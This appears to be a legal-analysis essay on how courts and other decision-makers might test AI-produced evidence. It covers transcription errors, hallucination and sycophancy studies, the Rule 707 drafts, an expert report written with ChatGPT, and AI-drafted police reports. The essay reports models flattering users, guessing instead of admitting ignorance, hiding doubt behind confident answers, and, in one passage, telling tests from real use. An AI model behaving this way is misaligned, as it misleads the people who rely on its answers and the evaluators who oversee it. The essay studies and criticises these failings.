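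Sometimes the document is missing, as when the detective asks for a summary of the neighbour's statement but forgets to attach it. A good system will point that out instead of making up a summary. Newer models seem better at this. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.8% on Anthropic's test of requests with missing context, up from 80.8% for the best earlier model.

### Narration: wording that hides doubt

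Roth imagines an eyewitness who tells police he is "damn sure" about a suspect. He means he is about 80% certain, but jurors who hear the phrase second-hand may take it to mean 99%, and they can't ask him.

An AI can widen that gap by strengthening someone else's words, as the first agent did when it turned "was happy with" into "confirmed". It can also leave its own doubts out of the answer. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) examines 240 responses in which two reasoning models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B, supported false claims. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and in 57% of these responses the steps expressed uncertainty. Most of those responses went on to assemble faulty evidence and reach a confident, wrong conclusion. A reader who saw only the final answer would not know about the earlier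 doubt.

The models were also poor at reporting that evidence was mixed. When a neutral answer was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one only 3.9% of the time with reasoning switched on, and GPT-5 Mini 17.5%. An official who asks whether a medical treatment works could easily get a clear yes or no when the research is mixed.

Demir tested whether language models would choose "none of these" when every other answer was wrong. He used passages from court opinions that cite an earlier case, and asked each model to choose what that case had decided from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he replaced the correct option with a wrong one. Six models still chose a wrong decision in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 questions, with Gemini 3.8 Flash doing so least often and the older GPT-4o-mini most often.

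One explanation Demir cites is that developers train and grade models in ways that reward guessing. On a five-option test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a blind guess scores 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. In a court filing, however, guessing is much worse than admitting ignorance.

A more cautious system can also miss right answers. Demir tested Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It wrongly picked a decision in 30% of the questions that had no right answer, fewer than any of the six language models. But it chose "none of these" in 26% of the questions that did have a right answer, and in practice someone would have to look those up.

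An AI can write just as fluently when something has gone wrong. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used 500 ordinary questions from Reddit and 500 that rested on a false assumption, and found that the tested models answered both kinds equally fluently. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, whether the questions were sound, its average score was 0.93 for the sound questions and 0.84 for those with a false assumption, a difference too small to rely on in a single case.

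### Sincerity: answers that follow the question

A model's answers can lean towards the user even if the model has no motive. Developers often train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. If people tend to choose the answer that agrees with them, the training rewards agreement. Researchers call the result sycophancy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that whether this training increases agreement depends on the bias in the comparisons.

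The wording of a prompt strongly affects whether a model challenges a false claim. Sathyanathan and colleagues tested models current in December 2025, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They put each claim to the models in five ways, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article backing the claim with evidence. Reasoning models left 26% to 42% of the false claims unchallenged on average, and 37% to 70% when the prompt was a demand. The officer in *Gibson* made a similar demand when he asked Copilot for the most impactful statement possible.

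Models differ widely in how often they reject questions that make no sense. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, describes a test of 100 questions that use real technical terms in meaningless combinations. The 88 model configurations tested clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of the questions. OpenAI's models improved from 12% for GPT-4o to 48% for GPT-5.4. Google's reached 48% with Gemini 3 Pro, then fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, but it was also one of the three models that graded the answers, which may have raised its score. Extra reasoning often made performance worse, perhaps because models used it to build an answer rather than to examine the question.

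The leading models have changed since then. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly better than Sonnet 4.6 on both hallucination and sycophancy. It also found that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The company had seen only modest effects on behaviour, but as the Volkswagen case shows, a good test result is weaker evidence about a system that can tell when it is being tested.

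Pressing a chatbot on its answer works less well than pressing a witness. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking only "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. If the neighbour had changed her story when Cole's lawyer asked that, the jury would have learned something about her, but a chatbot may change a correct answer just because it was questioned.

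Biased advice can still be useful to someone who knows about the bias. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest or share money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their side than against it. Even so, chatbot users with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than participants without a chatbot. The researchers attribute this to users expecting some flattery, allowing for it and learning from the rest. They also sent the opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found a similar average slant, with no upward trend over time.

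A detective who asked an AI "Why did Cole do it?" may remember that his question assumed Cole was guilty and discount the answer. Someone who receives only the answer, such as a prosecutor, can't do this without knowing how the question was worded. The prompt is often better evidence of this bias than the output.

### Where the comparison with a witness breaks down

A model can mislead without intending to, so questions about motive apply to the people behind it, including the company that trained it and whoever wrote the prompt. A chatbot's manner is not a reliable sign of whether a claim is true, since it can state true and false claims equally calmly.

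A chatbot also usually hasn't perceived the events it describes. The neighbour's statement is evidence partly because something happened outside her window and caused her to say it. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, uses two conditions from the philosophy of testimony, reference and causation, to ask when a model's statements about its own mind count as evidence. She traced the stock denial of consciousness to example dialogues that developers had added late in training. The same test is useful for claims about the world. No actual key caused the chatbot to write that Cole "still had a key", so the sentence is not a report, though it may be true by luck.

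This difference matters less when the AI works directly from a recording or a sensor. A transcription tool processes the sound of the conversation, so its text has a causal link to what people said, and it makes sense to ask which words it misrecognized.

An oath gets its force from fear of punishment, which has no real counterpart in an AI model. Developers can penalise false answers during training, but the finished model has nothing at stake in Cole's trial, so any deterrent has to act on someone who does, such as the officer who signs the report.

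Cross-examination distinguishes people from machines less clearly than it first appears to. Roth argues in a later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, that the rules rely on it too heavily even for people. An eyewitness who is sincerely mistaken may come through questioning very well. For machines, she proposes giving the other side better means of testing them rather than a general ban on their output.

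The largest difference is scale. If the neighbour has poor eyesight, only the few cases in which she is a witness are affected. If hundreds of police forces use one model that transcribes a local accent poorly, the same kind of error can enter thousands of files. Changing brands may not help, because developers often build one model from another. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper were trained on transcripts Whisper had produced, so a defect in Whisper can spread to them. Dahl and colleagues warned of a similar "monoculture" in law, in which many products inherit one model's distorted picture of the case law.

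Agreement between sources is weaker evidence when they share the same flaws. Two neighbours who separately name Cole support each other's accounts, but two chatbots with similar training may make the same mistake. In one of Demir's examples, all six language models chose the same wrong answer. Agreement between different kinds of systems was stronger evidence. Wrong citations fell by half when the best language model's answer was accepted only if a probability-based system chose the same one.

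Disagreement between programs is a useful warning of error. In its announcement of a seminar by Roth, the Santa Fe Institute mentions a homicide case in which two programs analysed identical DNA data and reached opposite results. At least one of them must have been wrong, and a court that had seen only one result would not have known there was a problem.

Repetition does make a flaw easier to find. Nobody can restage the van theft a thousand times to measure how often the neighbour gets it right, but a police force can run its transcription software on a thousand recordings with known contents. The error rate then shows how far to trust the tool in general, though not whether it erred in this case. Consistency can also lead people to trust a tool too much. Roth warns in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* that such tools may look more reliable than they are because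 they seem objective and their workings are hidden.

| Danger | AI counterpart | Sign of trouble | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Misheard speech, or text invented from noise | The claim turns on a name, a place or a "not", or the recording is poor | Listen to the recording before reading the transcript |
| Memory | Details lost from the working text, or facts and citations invented from training | A detail appears in none of the source documents | Find the passage in the original and read it |
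| Narration | Added certainty or missing conditions | The answer has no doubts, or uses a stronger word than the source | Compare the wording with the source, line by line |
| Sincerity | Agreement with the user, or a slant from the prompt or training | The answer is just what the user hoped for | Read the prompt, then ask a neutral version in a new session |

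## Choosing the legal test: hearsay, expert reliability or authentication

American evidence law has three tests that might exclude an unreliable AI-relayed claim: the hearsay rule, Rule 702 on expert opinions, and authentication. An AI's own conclusion can get past all three without anyone having to show that it is reliable.

### How an AI's conclusion can slip between the rules

Suppose a petrol station's camera recorded the van thief's face. An officer uploads a still to facial recognition software, which returns Cole's driving licence photo as the closest match. At trial, the prosecution calls the officer, who can operate the software but doesn't know how it compares faces.

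If Cole's lawyer objects that the match is hearsay, she will probably lose, because the rule covers only a person's statements. If she objects that nobody has authenticated the match, the officer can testify that he ran the search and it returned this match. If she objects that only an expert can give this kind of opinion, the prosecutor can answer that the officer is only describing what appeared on his screen. The jury could then hear that the software picked out Cole without hearing how often it picks out the wrong person.

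The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has no doubt that Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI to reach a conclusion. A party can therefore face a stricter test if its witness understands the software than if the witness doesn't.

In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule "squarely prevents" a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

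A judge worried about such testimony can exclude it under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. The Justice Department told the committee that judges can also already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. But both powers are discretionary, so two judges could treat the same match differently, and neither rule lists what the prosecution would have to prove about the software.

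Roth described how courts have for some time forced machine output into one of three existing categories: hearsay, physical evidence, or a method behind a human expert's opinion. She thought the results were incoherent, though not always bad.

### Testing AI output like an expert's opinion

Rule 702 requires the judge to check that an expert's opinion is reliable before the jury hears it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges could consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it gives wrong results, whether other specialists have reviewed it, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. Many courts still left questions of reliability to the jury, to consider when deciding how much weight to give the testimony. A 2023 amendment therefore stated in the rule that the party offering the expert must show the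 judge that the opinion is more likely than not reliable.

Under Rule 702, the judge would consider whether the match against Cole helps the jury, which it does only if the software can do something that jurors can't do by comparing the two photos themselves. The still has to be sharp enough to compare, and the software has to make few errors in tests on similar pictures of similar people. The officer must also have used the software properly, for example without retouching the still or trying several stills until one produced a suspect.

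The error rate also has to fit the kind of search the officer ran. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. If the officer searched a million licence photos, he should expect about ten false matches, and the real thief may not be in the database. A jury that heard only the rate for single comparisons could badly overestimate the chance that Cole is the thief.

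In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 that would have applied these requirements to output like the officer's. According to National Law Review's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence*, the rule would have held "machine-generated evidence" to the same standard as expert testimony, but only if a party offered the output without an expert and the same conclusion from a person would have counted as expert testimony. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

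Of the 59 written public comments submitted before the February 2026 deadline, three supported the draft as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some found the exception for simple instruments vague.

LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. That is true when an expert testifies, but those rules don't cover the officer who ran the search on Cole.

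Others worried that the rule would make matters worse, because setting conditions for using AI evidence without an expert might encourage lawyers to try it. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the text would probably bring more unreliable evidence into court. Roth replied to the point about doing without an expert in a comment letter, quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, that "the status quo already allows this." She seems right about the law as written, but some judges may now refuse such evidence because it strikes them as odd, and a published list of conditions could make them more willing to admit it.

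Commenters also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. The Justice Department told the committee that the problem had not materialised in court and that it would prefer to have no Rule 707. Nicole Owens, the federal defender, replied that her colleagues were already seeing evidence the rule would cover, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association made similar comments. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since the new requirements would often fall on prosecutors and benefit defenders.

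In testimony collected in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), one witness wanted the committee to write new standards for machines so that judges wouldn't have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that suit models and algorithms. The committee's Reporter, the law professor who drafts its rules, thought separate standards would be hard to apply when an expert testified about an AI's conclusion, because the court would have to use one standard for the AI and another for the expert.

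### The May 2026 redraft

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules responded with a redraft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated output and drops the exception for simple instruments. The proponent would ordinarily have to have an expert explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would be entitled to reasonable notice. The rule would not apply to facts that courts accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them, such as distances from Google Maps.

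The committee took its definition of AI from a federal statute, which defines it as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people set, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Read literally, that includes a smart thermostat. The breadth may not matter much, because the rule applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. But the Justice Department, which uses a different definition, was concerned about the many tools that combine AI with other software.

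A draft note suggests what a judge should normally consider:

- whether the training data represent the kind of people involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opponent have access to it
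- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why it works

An insurer choosing a fraud detection tool could use the same list.

The note also recommends that judges usually exclude the output of systems whose results nobody can explain, but the proponent can overcome this through an expert who shows how developers trained the system and proves, for example with validation studies, that it rarely errs. This seems workable for facial recognition, because researchers can test the software on thousands of faces whose identities they know. Testing the detective's chatbot in a similar way would require a large set of solved thefts and the notes that detectives made before solving them. The testers would also have to check the model's training data for reports of the answers.

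Even under the redraft, the jury might not hear from an expert. Roth assumed that the duty to "provide" one would not always require live testimony, since parties already submit experts' conclusions to judges by affidavit. Once the judge had admitted the output, a lay witness could present it. The committee considered also requiring an expert at trial, whom opponents could have cross-examined, but its members preferred the more flexible version. The note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

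The redraft also has a gap that may be more important for chatbots. It covers a machine's conclusion only if the same conclusion from a person would be expert testimony. The facial match meets that condition. The chatbot's naming of Cole from a list of times, places and former employees arguably doesn't, because guessing at a thief from notes is not a recognised expertise. If a person offered that guess in court, the other side could object under Rule 602, which requires witnesses to have first-hand knowledge. That objection may not keep out the chatbot's guess, because the chatbot isn't a witness and the detective has first-hand knowledge of what he read on his screen.

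None of this is law yet. In June 2026, the redraft went to the Standing Committee, which supervises the federal rules committees, for information rather than a vote. A meeting followed in Boston on October 15, with time set aside for technical experts and practising lawyers. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the meeting's purpose as evaluating whether the rule is needed and, if so, how to write it.

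The prospects for a rule look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators and how to define AI. Even if the project is revived, a rule could be years away. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* put it more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. The Standing Committee next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*.

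### When the expert relied on ChatGPT

Requiring an expert helps only if the opinion is the expert's own. A Texas lawsuit over a fatal 2020 explosion at Watson Grinding, a Houston factory, shows what can happen when it isn't. The plaintiffs sued 3M, which was responsible for maintaining the factory's gas detection system. 3M hired an engineer to write an independent report on the accident. According to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026), the engineer charged $475 an hour, or $90,000 in total, for 30 pages.

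Before trial, a lawyer for the plaintiffs noticed a five-page document that looked AI-generated. The lawyers paused the engineer's deposition (questioning under oath) for three hours while someone gathered his 350 pages of ChatGPT logs. 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* reported that he had asked for "an exceptional expert witness report" showing how 3M was 0% at fault. He had also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?" CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reported the plaintiffs' claim that ChatGPT had created more than 80% of the report.

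3M then tried to disqualify its own expert, and the plaintiffs called him to the stand instead. In August 2026, the jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors, according to *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), an announcement by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Arnold & Itkin.

The verdict is hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because other juries have heard claims about the same explosion and reached very different results. One had already found 3M 49% responsible and awarded seven victims more than $118 million (Shrake, 2025, *Jury Awards $118M for Victims of Watson Grinding Explosion*). Another blamed Watson Grinding alone (Casady, 2026, *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial*). The 30% figure lies between them, so it is weak evidence of how much the AI report hurt 3M.

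The case is better evidence about how to expose a bad report. The plaintiffs couldn't cross-examine ChatGPT, but they could question the engineer about the logs. The prompt showed that the conclusion had come before the analysis, much like the officer's instructions to Copilot in *Gibson*. The plaintiffs were also lucky that someone noticed the five pages. An opponent can avoid relying on such luck by asking every expert for prompts and logs from the start.

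Using a chatbot need not disqualify an expert. Cooper, Harmon and Donato's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* describes a product liability case in which a federal court in New York allowed testimony from an expert who had used ChatGPT to confirm an opinion he or she had already formed about a safer design. A judge can ask what the expert concluded before using the chatbot, and whether the expert can defend that conclusion without it. The chatbot's agreement adds little support, because these systems readily agree with their users.

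### Treating AI statements as hearsay

In an article forthcoming in the *Harvard Law Review*, Bellin proposes to close the gap by expanding the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. In the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, he argues that people are "the most complex machines of all" and that evidence law already has a way of handling what they tell a witness. Courts generally exclude such statements, and the rest of the hearsay framework identifies which ones they should admit. He finds this framework surprisingly well suited to AI.

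With this change, the detective could no longer tell the jury that the chatbot had named Cole, unless the prosecution found a ground for admitting the answer. The hearsay rule covers any factual statement offered as true, so it wouldn't matter whether guessing who committed a theft counts as expertise.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considered hearsay law in May and thought it a poor fit for AI. It reasoned that cross-examination is the solution to hearsay and that "an AI process cannot be cross-examined".

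That objection is too broad as stated. Nobody can cross-examine a dead eyewitness either, yet hearsay law still governs her statement and excludes it unless an exception applies. Roth groups machine output with the statements of absent declarants and information from animals such as sniffer dogs, because cross-examination can't expose the flaws in any of them. If a court admits an absent person's statement, Rule 806 lets the opponent attack that person's credibility, for instance by showing that they said something different on another occasion.

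The committee borrows from hearsay law in its own redraft. In the note, it suggests that an opponent might attack an AI's conclusion by showing earlier inconsistencies, "akin to Rule 806", and the notice provision follows the one in Rule 807, the residual exception for hearsay. So the absence of cross-examination can't by itself justify rejecting the hearsay approach.

Excluding hearsay encourages the proponent to bring the speaker to court, which suggests a better version of the objection. If the judge excludes the detective's account of what the neighbour said, the prosecution can call the neighbour. But the prosecution has no equivalent witness to call in place of the chatbot's answer, so the answer must fit an exception to be admitted.

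Many hearsay exceptions would not fit AI output. Pace Haub Law extends its point about excited utterances to present sense impressions and dying declarations. The exception for dying declarations assumes that people who expect to die soon have a reason to tell the truth, and a chatbot has no such expectation. A judge who applied these exceptions literally would exclude nearly all AI output, including output from well-tested tools.

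The residual exception is more promising because it doesn't depend on a particular state of mind. To decide whether a facial recognition match was trustworthy enough, a judge would ask for nearly the same evidence as under Rule 702.

The hearsay route would still differ in a useful way, because a proponent cannot use the residual exception if they could reasonably obtain better evidence, such as the neighbour's own testimony. A reliable tool can meet Rule 702's standards even if better evidence is available.

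Hearsay law also sensibly lets one party use the other's own statements against it without proving that they are reliable. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a heater's thermostat has a known fault, and the heater later starts a fire. If the law treated the chatbot's answer as the shop's own statement, the customer could use it in a lawsuit against the shop. An expert-reliability rule might instead require the customer to validate the shop's own software.

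Bellin's approach would still require drafters to define AI, which caused so much trouble for Rule 707. A narrow definition would leave some conclusions outside both rules, while a broad one could force parties to find an exception for every breath test and GPS reading. The drafters would also have to revise Rule 801(a)'s definition of a statement, which requires an intent to assert something, because it is unclear what that would mean for software.

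The expert-reliability test works best for a tool with a defined task, because someone can measure how well the tool performs it. For an open-ended chatbot, the hearsay approach works better, because a party is unlikely to have error rates for the exact question a detective typed. It makes sense to exclude the chatbot's answer until the party finds a better source or a reason to trust the answer.

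### Examining the process instead of a witness

Evidence law might also rely less on witnesses. Much modern evidence comes from standardised procedures that no single witness can vouch for, so Cheng and Nunn (2019) argue in *Beyond the Witness* for a "process perspective" on evidence. Their proposed reforms include a "process-based hearsay rule" that would let opponents examine such a procedure directly.

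Cole's lawyer might get access to the facial recognition software and test it herself. She could upload other stills from the same camera, showing people whose identities she knows, and count the errors. The jury would learn more from the results than from an hour of questioning the officer.

In her reply, *Beyond Cross-Examination*, Roth agreed that courtroom safeguards test processes poorly, and she welcomed the proposed hearsay rule. But she doubted that evidence divides neatly into what comes from people and what comes from processes. A human expert's opinion, for example, draws on what the expert learned from a graduate adviser, articles and informants.

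The 3M case supports her doubt. The plaintiffs had to examine how the engineer had produced his report, even though it looked like a person's opinion. Presenting an AI's conclusion through a human witness should therefore not reduce the opponent's access to the prompts, inputs and test results behind it.

Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) already lets a party authenticate an item by describing the process or system that produced it and showing that it "produces an accurate result". This sounds like a reliability test, and the courts that admitted the Google Earth image and the blood results treated the machines' accuracy as a matter of authentication.

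Authentication has a low standard of proof, which is a problem here. Suppose the software company's engineer testifies that the program is accurate, and an independent scientist testifies that it often fails on dark images like the one from the petrol station. Rule 901(b)(9) would allow the judge to admit the match because a jury might reasonably believe the engineer. Rule 702 would require the judge to weigh both witnesses and exclude the match if the scientist was more convincing.

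For this reason, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules wrote in its draft note that output meeting the expert-reliability standard would automatically satisfy Rule 901(b)(9), but that satisfying Rule 901(b)(9) would not be enough to admit it. Rule 901(b)(9)'s lower standard is reasonable for output such as an exact copy of a phone's contents, which the opponent can compare with the phone, but it is too weak for a conclusion that nobody can check in this way.

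Authentication is also the main test for fakes. If a video appears to show Cole taking the van, current rules usually allow a witness who recognises him to authenticate it, even if it is an AI fake. The committee has prepared a possible Rule 901(c) for such disputes. Cole would first have to present enough evidence for a court to find that someone had fabricated the video with AI. The prosecution would then have to show that the video was more likely genuine than not.

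A Justice Department lawyer asked how anyone could make that first showing if a fake is undetectable. The Reporter suggested looking at which device the file came from and whether it was stored with other genuine files. That would help only an opponent with access to the device. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who replied to a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, had seen one of these disputes. The committee has not proposed the rule for adoption.

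### Matching the test to the output

The best test depends on how the output could be wrong and how someone can check it. A caseworker or an insurer can ask for the evidence used in that test without following courtroom procedure.

| Kind of output | Example | Test that suits it | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's words, transcribed, translated or reworded | A tidier version of the neighbour's remark | Hearsay, applied to the person's statement | The person, or a reason to accept the statement without them, and the original words |
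| A copy or reading from a fixed process that someone can check | An exact copy of a phone's contents | Authentication under Rule 901(b)(9) | Proof that the process is accurate and that it started from the right data |
| A conclusion that would take expertise | A facial match, or a pattern found in phone data | The requirements of Rule 702, even if no expert testifies | Tests in similar conditions, the relevant error rate and a record of how the operator used the tool |
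| A human expert's opinion prepared with AI | An engineer's accident report | Rule 702, applied to both the expert and the tool | The prompts and logs, and what the expert concluded beforehand |
| A chatbot's factual claim or guess that no special expertise supports | "Cole probably did it" | Exclusion by default, as with hearsay | A source that someone can read or question |
| An item that may be an AI fake | A video of Cole taking the van | Authentication, with stronger proof once there is evidence of a fake | The original device and file, and an account of who has handled them |

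A single sentence can need more than one of these tests. The chatbot claimed that a neighbour saw Cole drive the van away and that Cole still had a key. The hearsay test suits the sighting, which came from the neighbour, while exclusion by default suits the claim about the key, which the chatbot added.

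## Judging records written by AI in the course of routine work

A court can learn a patient's temperature from a hospital chart without hearing from the nurse who took it. The chart is hearsay, but American courts usually admit it because hospitals keep such charts routinely and depend on them. Police officers and doctors now use AI to draft similar records, and some of the reasons for trusting the chart do not apply to those drafts.

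### What makes a business record trustworthy

The business records exception, Rule 803(6), requires that someone with knowledge of the event made the record, or supplied the information in it, at or near the time. The organisation must have kept the record as part of its regular activity, and must make such records as a regular practice. The wording quoted in *Evidentiary Foundations* (2020) covers any "business, organization, occupation, or calling", so a hospital or a charity qualifies as well as a company.

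A records custodian or another qualified witness has to confirm these points, in testimony or in a written certificate. The opponent can still keep the record out by showing that its source or preparation indicates "a lack of trustworthiness", as the website Crushendo quotes the rule.

The treatise chapter *§ 33.10 Business Records* quotes the drafters on why business records tend to be accurate. Organisations check them systematically and have experience of relying on them. The people who make the same kind of record every day develop "habits of precision", and their job requires them to be accurate.

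Suppose a warehouse clerk counts the pallets every morning. She sees the pallets herself and writes the number down before she can forget it. Her employer may discipline her for careless counts. If she writes 40 instead of 14, the warehouse will promise customers goods it doesn't have, and someone will soon look for the mistake. This partly makes up for the lack of cross-examination, because an error can come to light without a lawyer questioning the clerk.

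### Records made for lawsuits, and information from outsiders

An organisation can routinely make records for the wrong reasons. *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) arose from a fatal collision between a train and a car. Two days after the collision, a railway manager and a state official interviewed the train's engineer, who signed a statement and died before the trial. The railway offered the statement as a business record, but the Supreme Court refused to treat it as one because the "primary utility" of such reports was "in litigating, not in railroading". The railway did not rely on the engineer's account to run its trains, so its daily work would not have exposed an error in it.

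Rule 803(6) does not turn *Palmer* into a separate test of motive. Its drafters noted that courts had not traditionally excluded business records for being self-serving, and left judges to consider motive when assessing a record's trustworthiness.

In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), New York's highest court held that the state's business records law did not cover a police officer's report about a motorcyclist killed in a collision with a truck. The officer had arrived after the collision and written down what bystanders told him. He had a duty to write the report, but the bystanders had no duty to give an accurate account. The federal drafters took the same view, so a bystander's statement needs its own hearsay exception even if the officer recorded it perfectly.

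Police reports face a further limit in Rule 803(8), the exception for public records. The rule admits records of what officials observed while under a legal duty to report it, but in criminal cases it excludes what law enforcement personnel observed. Congress was concerned that officers' observations are less reliable when the officers are in conflict with a suspect. In *United States v. Oates* (1977), a federal appeals court in New York refused to let prosecutors avoid this limit by offering a government chemist's report as a business record. Other courts have been more willing to admit such records, for example when the author testifies or the record covers something routine, such as a serial number.

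In a criminal trial, then, the prosecution usually has to call the officer to testify. But a report can greatly affect a case before anyone testifies. Prosecutors read it when they decide on charges, judges may read it when they decide whether to hold someone in jail, and many defendants plead guilty without a trial.

### How Draft One writes a police report

Axon's Draft One is the most popular software for drafting police reports, according to EFF, a digital rights group that opposes its use. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains the process. When an officer stops recording, the body camera's audio uploads automatically and speech recognition software transcribes it. Five minutes after the recording ends, the officer can request a draft. The officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length.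 The software suggests details that the transcript may lack, which the officer can add by typing or dictating. A language model then turns the transcript and the added details into a narrative.

By default, the model writes in the first person, as in "I approached the driver", before the officer has asserted any such thing. It also cannot include what nobody said aloud, so if the officer saw mud on Cole's boots but didn't mention it, the officer has to add it. The model sometimes leaves a bracketed note where information seems to be missing, and the software won't accept the report until the officer has dealt with the note.

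Departments can switch on other safeguards. One inserts absurd sentences in the draft, such as a claim that an international spy network consisted of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Another requires the officer to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words. Neither safeguard shows that the officer checked the facts, because an officer can delete an absurd sentence without noticing a wrong street name, and moving words around counts as changing them. The officers in the *Soriano* case used a harder test: they planted believable mistakes in a translated statement. Draft One could do the same by altering street names, keeping a record of the changes, and blocking the report if any altered name remained.

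Axon turns Draft One off by default for felonies and for incidents that led to an arrest, but a department can turn it on for both. Before using the text, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it in detail and are willing to testify to its accuracy.

Until recently, Draft One did not save the first draft of a report. EFF reported in July 2025 that the tool kept no copy once an officer had pasted the text into the department's records system and closed the window. An Axon product manager had explained that this was "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers. If an officer's testimony later contradicted the report, the officer could blame the AI, and nobody could check that claim against the original draft.

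Axon has since added a setting, off by default, that keeps the original draft. Even when it is on, Draft One does not store what the officer typed or dictated before the software generated the draft. Suppose the first draft says that Cole "seemed nervous" and nobody says so on the recording. The officer may have typed it, or the model may have made it up. The saved draft would show only that the phrase was there before the officer began editing.

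In *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson points out that a police report can determine someone's liberty. He worries that a model may fill gaps with facts or legally useful phrases that such reports usually contain. He also argues that authorship matters, according to *AI-Generated Police Reports* (Fan, 2025), a review of his work. An officer who writes the first draft has to decide what happened and take responsibility for saying so, whereas an officer given an AI draft decides whether to object to an existing account.

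### Applying the exception to an AI-drafted report

Suppose an officer with a body camera interviews Cole's neighbour, visits Cole and drafts the report with Draft One. If the officer is later unavailable and someone offers the report in a civil case, a judge would have to go through the conditions of Rule 803(6). A prosecutor or an insurer deciding how far to trust the report can go through the same conditions.

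Timing is the easiest condition to meet, because AI can write the draft within minutes. But speed protects against forgetting only if someone who remembers the event reads the draft promptly. An officer who signs it three days later may have forgotten the details needed to correct it.

The officer has knowledge of the event, and the software has only a transcript. A sentence in the report therefore meets the knowledge condition if the officer saw or heard what it describes and checked the sentence. Axon advises officers to narrate aloud during a call so that the transcript contains more of what they see. This makes the draft more complete, but it also bases the draft on the officer's spoken interpretation. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) contrasts a suspect who reached "toward" his waistband with one who reached "into" it. If the officer says the wrong word in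 a tense moment, or the software mishears the right one, the draft may wrongly suggest that the suspect was reaching for a gun.

The department makes these reports as a regular practice, but the drafters had in mind the precision of people who habitually write records, and the officer is now mostly reviewing one. In RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), the criminologist Ian Adams argues that officers are very likely to remember less of an incident if they review a report than if they write it. He recommends that officers start with their own notes or outline, have the model turn them into a draft, and then edit every sentence.

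Weaker memory would affect another hearsay exception. Under Rule 803(5), if a witness can no longer remember an event well enough to testify fully, a court can let them read out a record that they made or adopted while the event was fresh in their mind. The record has to accurately reflect what the witness knew, and an officer who skimmed the draft before signing can't honestly vouch for that.

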